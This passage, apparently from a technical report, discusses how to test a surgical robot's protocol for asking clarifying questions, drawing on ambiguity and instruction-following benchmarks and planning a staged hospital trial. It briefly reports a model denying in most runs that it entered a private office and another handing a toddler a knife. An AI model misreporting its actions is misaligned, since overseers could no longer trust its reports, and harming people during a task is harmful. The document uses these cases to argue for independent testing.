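In one simulation, a robot vehicle had to predict which of five hallways a simulated driver would take. RCIP asked for help in 27% of trials and KnowNo in 58%, with success rates of 86% and 87%. The difference in help requests was much smaller when a real robot arm sorted household objects into three bins. RCIP asked for help in 87% of those tasks and KnowNo in 98%, with success rates of 76% and 75%. Better calibration cannot remove many questions if the model is poor at predicting what the person wants.

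In a simulated house, RCIP succeeded in 86% of tasks with a reported help rate of zero, while a robot that never asked for help succeeded in 61%. This difference is hard to explain, because questions cannot account for it if neither robot received help.

If both limits are very low, there may be no combination of settings that meets them. The hospital at least learns before an operation that it has to improve the model or accept more errors or questions. The guarantee is weaker for tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can lead to situations that the calibration did not cover. With limits of 15% for errors and 30% for questions, the guarantee for these tasks is only that the robot asks in at most 45% of them.

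A limit on the average rate also does not control when the questions come. A robot could stay within 30% for the whole day and still ask five questions in the worst minute of an operation. Lidard and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, and they counted requests for help but did not measure workload or trust. A hospital would have to measure separately whether fewer questions leave surgeons less burdened and more attentive.

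### When people would rather the robot tried

A robot that asks fewer questions should not refuse more requests as a result. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused, and notes that this is relevant to how heavily designers should penalize refusals. Designers can reasonably follow this preference for tasks that are easy to undo. For example, if a surgeon asks for an angled clamp and the tray has none, the robot can hold out the nearest match and say what it is.

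A preference for trying does not make an irreversible task safe to attempt, but the robot can still do the reversible part. If a surgeon tells it to cut a vessel that it cannot identify with confidence, it could move the scissors into position, hold them open at a safe distance, and ask the surgeon to point to the vessel. The surgeon would see that the robot was helping, even though it had not cut anything.

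A hospital could also raise the penalty for refusing in Derner's loss matrix. This would make the robot ask in some cases where it now refuses, but it would never make the robot act in those cases, because the penalty for refusing does not affect the choice between acting and asking.

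## Testing a protocol before relying on it

A protocol can fail in use even if the hospital chose its thresholds, wording and limits on questions carefully, because most of the evidence behind those choices comes from other tasks and other people. The hospital therefore has to test the robot and the surgical team together, and measure both the errors the safeguards prevent and the burden they add.

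### Six measures to report together

- **Wrong actions:** the share of requests after which the robot offers the wrong clamp or does something nobody requested. Failed grips on the right clamp need a separate count.
- **Missed ambiguities:** the share of ambiguous requests that the robot carries out without asking.
- **Unneeded questions:** the share of clear requests that the robot asks about.
- **Completion time:** the time from the end of the request until the surgeon holds the right clamp, including any exchange of a wrong one.
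- **Workload:** the surgeon's ratings on a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things.
- **Accepted wrong confirmations:** the share of the robot's wrong read-backs and confirmations that the person approves or leaves uncorrected.

A useless protocol can score perfectly on some of these measures. Suppose a surgeon makes 100 requests, 10 of them ambiguous. When the robot guesses what an ambiguous request means, it is right half the time. Each question it asks takes 8 seconds, and the surgeon always answers correctly.

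| Measure | Robot that never asks | Robot that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 5 | 0 |
| Missed ambiguities | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unneeded questions | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Time spent on questions | 0 min | 13 min |
| Right decision about whether to ask | 90% | 10% |

A single accuracy figure can mislead. In the last row, the robot that never asks scores 90%, although it misses every ambiguity. Refusals also need to be counted separately. Derner mentions a recent benchmark that scores asking and refusing as one outcome, which would hide a robot's refusals of clear requests.

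Testers can't easily measure how often a surgeon accepts a wrong confirmation from a robot, because wrong confirmations are rare. If 1% of the robot's confirmations are wrong, a test with 1,000 confirmations gives only about ten chances to see whether the surgeon notices, so the tester has to plant wrong ones.

### What paired instructions can show

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 written instructions for a kitchen robot, arranged in 1,000 pairs. One instruction in a pair might tell the robot to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other just into "a mug", in a kitchen that has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. Because the two versions share a scene and nearly all their words, comparing a detector's responses to them can show whether it responds to the missing detail or just to unusual wording. Language models drafted the instructions, and people checked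 them.

In 42% of the pairs, the missing detail is a matter of preference, so the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, the robot can infer the detail from common sense, such as needing a toaster to toast bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate, and here too the robot should usually work out the answer itself. A robot should therefore ask about only 420 of the 2,000 instructions, so one that never asked would be right not to ask 79% of the time.

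Several of the methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested asked for help at much the same rate whatever the kind of instruction. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, KnowNo never asked, so it scored 100% on clear, common sense and safety instructions and 0% on preferences, where it should have asked. With Llama 2, LofreeCP, another conformal method, asked about nearly everything and scored 99% on preferences and 0% on the rest. KnowNo with Llama 3 asked for help with about half of the instructions of every kind, so its questions were no better targeted than random ones.

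The researchers also measured what share of the intended action's keywords appeared in the options each method kept. With GPT-4, KnowNo's options contained 9% of the keywords for clear instructions and 2% for preferences. A simple prompt that had the model give one answer and label it "certain" or "uncertain" reached 69% and 33%.

These results do not refute KnowNo. The same researchers also tested it on KnowNo's own set of 300 simpler tasks, with only three or four objects in a scene, and it succeeded 79% of the time while asking about at least 80% of the tasks. An AmbiK kitchen averages about 23 objects, and the plans have several steps, so the language model may often have failed to propose the right action at all. The language models are also old by current standards.

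A hospital could still model its own test on AmbiK. Staff could write pairs of requests for the same tray, such as "the long curved clamp" and "the clamp", and add requests whose missing detail is obvious from the stage of the operation. They would then need to adjust the results for the mix of requests they expect. Half of AmbiK's instructions are ambiguous versions, whereas clarifications make up about 11% of interactions in which one person instructs another, according to research that Ivanova and colleagues cite.

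A written test like this one covers only the decision whether to ask. AmbiK describes each kitchen as a list of objects, so a detector never has to find the mugs in a camera image. The researchers also did not score the wording of the questions.

### Scenes in which the words matter

Even a test with a camera and an arm may not show whether a robot understood an instruction. If the tray holds only a clamp, the robot can succeed by picking up whatever it sees, whether or not it understood the surgeon. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that many robot benchmarks have this flaw and that high success rates on them can hide how little a model uses the instruction. It bases this argument on earlier studies. The results for LangForce also support it, because its model did almost as well without instructions as with them.

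Guo and colleagues measure the problem with "scene entropy", the uncertainty about the task that remains when someone has seen the scene but not heard the instruction. A tray with one clamp to fetch has 0 bits, and a tray with four equally likely clamps has 2 bits. The scenes in RoboFollow average 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO, a common benchmark for robot arms, averages 0.88 bits, and two of its four parts have 0 bits.

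The researchers trained nine models on simulated tasks, then tested each one with familiar scenes and instructions, with objects in new positions, with new combinations of familiar words, and with both changes. They scored the choice of target ("intent") separately from the movement ("execution"), so a robot that reached for the right block but dropped it still got credit for intent.

In one scene, the robot had to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". With the familiar layout, the model π0.5 scored 99.1% for intent on instructions of this kind. When the researchers swapped objects such as the red and green balls, its score fell to 45.5%. The older π0 fell from 98.2% to 0%, and five other models also scored 0%.

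Without any instruction, π0.5 scored only 16% in the familiar layout, so the models did not ignore the words completely. More likely, it had learned to connect each phrase with a fixed place on the table. A surgical robot trained on a tray that always has the long curved clamp at the far left could do the same, and nobody would notice until a nurse laid out the tray differently.

A designer can't tell from a model's answers to questions whether the robot will follow instructions when objects change places. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about objects and positions. After it was trained to control a robot arm, its intent score on related tasks was 67.9% with the familiar layout and 6.3% with objects swapped.

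The drop might be smaller for a model trained on many layouts, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. In their trial on a real robot, success fell from 20 of 40 attempts on familiar instructions to 6 of 40 on new ones. This result is also only suggestive, because the two sets contained different tasks and four of the six successes came from one instruction. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a similar test on a real robot with 11 overlapping tasks, in which either the scene or the wording changes and the other stays fixed.

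RoboFollow's instructions are all clear, so a robot never needs to ask for clarification. A hospital would have to combine RoboFollow's method with AmbiK's by giving the robot both a clear and an ambiguous request for each arrangement of the tray.

### From written scenarios to a moving robot

Models can also behave well in a written scenario and badly when they control a robot in the same scenario. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the models read about a situation, they were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

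The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so a household should not expect a rate of 30%. For a protocol tested on text, the important result is the gap between the two versions. A written scenario includes the facts that the person is a toddler and the object is a knife, but a robot has to establish both from its camera and retain them while it moves.

The same applies to CATWAY, whose low losses were measured on written scenes. Suppose a detector asks about 95% of ambiguous requests when it receives a correct list of the instruments, but the camera finds only one of the four clamps in 20% of real scenes. If the robot treats "the clamp" as clear in those scenes, it will ask about only 76% of ambiguous requests overall (0.95 × 0.80). A hospital can measure this drop by running every test case twice, once with a correct written description and once with only the camera image.

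Testers should also compare a robot's reports of completion with a separate record of its movements, and never use the reports to decide whether it succeeded. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

Refusals also need testing with a real arm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled real robot arms and were asked to do five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task, so refusing one hazardous request is weak evidence that a model will refuse another. The refusal count does not show how many of the other trials ended in a dangerous action, because a robot can also fail at a task without refusing it.

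### How many trials are enough

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its test, but its true error rate could still be about 2%. If a robot makes an unsafe error with probability p in each trial, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot carries out no unsafe instructions in 142 trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its rate of unsafe actions at about 3/142, or 2.1%. At that rate, a robot given 1,000 unsafe instructions would carry out about 21 of them. A single unsafe action in the 142 trials would raise the limit to about 3.3%.

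The approximation works for about 30 trials or more. With fewer, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower limit, but it is still high. The surgical detector was tested on five examples of each type of ambiguity, so even if it caught all five of one type, its true miss rate for that type could plausibly be as high as 45%.

CATWAY received the same 142 instructions in all six set-ups, so the repetition does not lower the 2.1% limit for each set-up. The limit also applies only to instructions like those tested, so a hospital that tested 142 requests for clamps would learn almost nothing about requests to cut.

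A hospital needs 300 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If a surgeon requests 20 high-risk actions per shift, collecting 3,000 trials would take 150 shifts. Recordings and simulation can supply that many trials much faster, which is one reason to use them before real operations.

Comparing two protocols can also take many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong actions from 3% to 1.5%, a hospital needs about 1,500 requests with each protocol. Larger differences take fewer trials to detect. If surgeons accept 50% of wrong confirmations under one protocol and 25% under another, about 55 planted errors per protocol are enough. Requests from the same surgeon tend to resemble each other, so 1,500 requests from 30 surgeons are more informative than 1,500 from three.

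### A staged trial for the clamp robot

The trial should begin where a mistake harms nobody. The robot moves to the next stage only after it stays within limits that the hospital wrote down before seeing any results.

The testers start with recorded speech and keep the robot arm switched off. Surgeons and nurses with different accents record requests, answers and the word "stop", some through masks. The testers mix in suction, alarms and other people's talk at several volumes, and include sentences in which "clamp" is an order to an assistant rather than to the robot. They count recognition errors separately for words that change the action, such as "long", "short", "curved" and "straight". The test speakers should not be the people whose recordings the designers used to adjust the system.

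In simulation, the robot sees trays with one clamp, four clamps, two identical clamps, and clamps under gauze. The test repeats each request with several tray arrangements and several wordings. Derner cites a finding that equivalent phrasings can shift the rate at which a software agent acts by tens of percentage points. The scored scenes must also be new to the robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one way to do this. Each language model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid robot, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

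In a mock operation, a surgical team operates on a model of a patient while a real robot hands over the instruments. A question to the surgeon about another patient, an alarm, or bleeding in the model interrupts the work. At moments fixed in advance, the robot names the wrong clamp, and an observer records whether anyone objects. One planted error should come early and another after at least 40 correct requests, to show whether the team's attention fades.

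The team should know that the robot may make mistakes during the test, but not when or how often. This warning will probably make people more alert than usual, so the test may underestimate how many wrong confirmations they would accept in ordinary work.

Supervised use comes last, and the robot can start by staying still. During real operations, it listens and records which clamp it would have fetched or what it would have asked, while the scrub nurse does the work. The testers check the robot's choice against the clamp that the surgeon accepts from the nurse. If the robot does well, it can begin to hand over instruments in operations with a low risk of heavy bleeding, with the nurse ready to take over. The testers must not deliberately introduce errors once a patient is on the operating table.

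### Comparing protocols in mock operations

Good results are hard to interpret without a comparison. Each of 30 teams could do three mock operations: one with a robot that confirms every request, one with a robot that asks when it is unsure and otherwise announces its choice, and one with a human scrub nurse. Randomising the order keeps practice from favouring one protocol and avoids the main weakness of the checklist trials that compared an earlier period with a later one.

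Suppose each operation contains 50 ordinary requests, five of them ambiguous, and each robot also makes two planted errors per operation. That gives 1,500 ordinary requests and 60 planted errors for each robot protocol. The table shows invented results, the limits for the selective robot, and the change that a failure would justify.

| Measure | Confirms every request | Asks if unsure, announces the rest | Limit | Change if it fails |
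|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clamps offered | 39 of 1,500 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,500 (1.6%) | 3% | Fix the step that failed: hearing, choice or grip |
| Missed ambiguities | 0 of 150 | 15 of 150 (10%) | 20% | Lower the threshold for asking |
| Unneeded questions | 1,350 of 1,350 | 54 of 1,350 (4%) | 10% | Give the detector better information about the tray and the operation |
| Median completion time (nurse: 5 s) | 14 s | 7 s | 8 s | Shorten the wording or agree more defaults |
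| Workload out of 100 (nurse: 44) | 58 | 47 | 50 | Move questions to planned pauses |
| Planted errors accepted | 21 of 60 (35%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 25% | Show the chosen clamp, or wait for an answer |

For each rate, the hospital should require the whole plausible range, not just the result, to be below the limit. The selective robot meets the limits for wrong clamps (about 1.0% to 2.4%) and missed ambiguities (about 6% to 16%), but clearly fails the limit for planted errors (about 42% to 68%).

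The hospital should not start supervised use based on these results, even though the selective robot offered fewer wrong clamps and took half the time. Surgeons let more than half of the wrong announcements pass, so keeping wrong clamps low depends on the robot rarely choosing wrongly. If noise or new instruments made it choose wrongly more often, the announcements would stop fewer than half of the extra errors.

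The results in the table are also a reason not to confirm every instruction, since that protocol fails the same limit and doubles the completion time. A better change would be to have the robot hold its open gripper over the chosen clamp while it speaks. The hospital would then repeat the mock operations with new teams, because the original teams have learned to expect planted errors.

### When to stop

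During supervised use, some events should halt the trial immediately, pending an investigation. For the clamp robot, these would include any movement after someone says "stop", any unintended contact with a person, and any action on the hospital's confirmation list that the robot starts without an explicit yes. A single case is enough, because each breaks a rule that should always hold.

The trial needs a numerical rule for when wrong clamps should pause it, since a few will occur even if the robot works as expected. If the hospital accepts a rate of 3%, it could review each block of 100 requests and pause the trial when a block contains seven or more wrong clamps. This would happen in about 3% of blocks if the true rate were 3%, and in about 88% if it were 10%.

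Frequent reviews also cause some false alarms. If the true rate is exactly 3%, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause over ten blocks is about 27%. That seems acceptable, because a pause only means the nurse hands over the instruments while someone checks the recordings. Someone other than the robot's designers should decide whether to restart.

The hospital should complete the trial even if the first results are good. After 100 requests without a wrong clamp, the true error rate could still plausibly be 3%. The staff also have to restart the count after any change that could affect the robot's choices, such as retraining the model, replacing the microphone or adding a new set of clamps. They can rerun the recordings and simulations overnight, and repeat the mock operations if the change affects what the robot says or when it asks.
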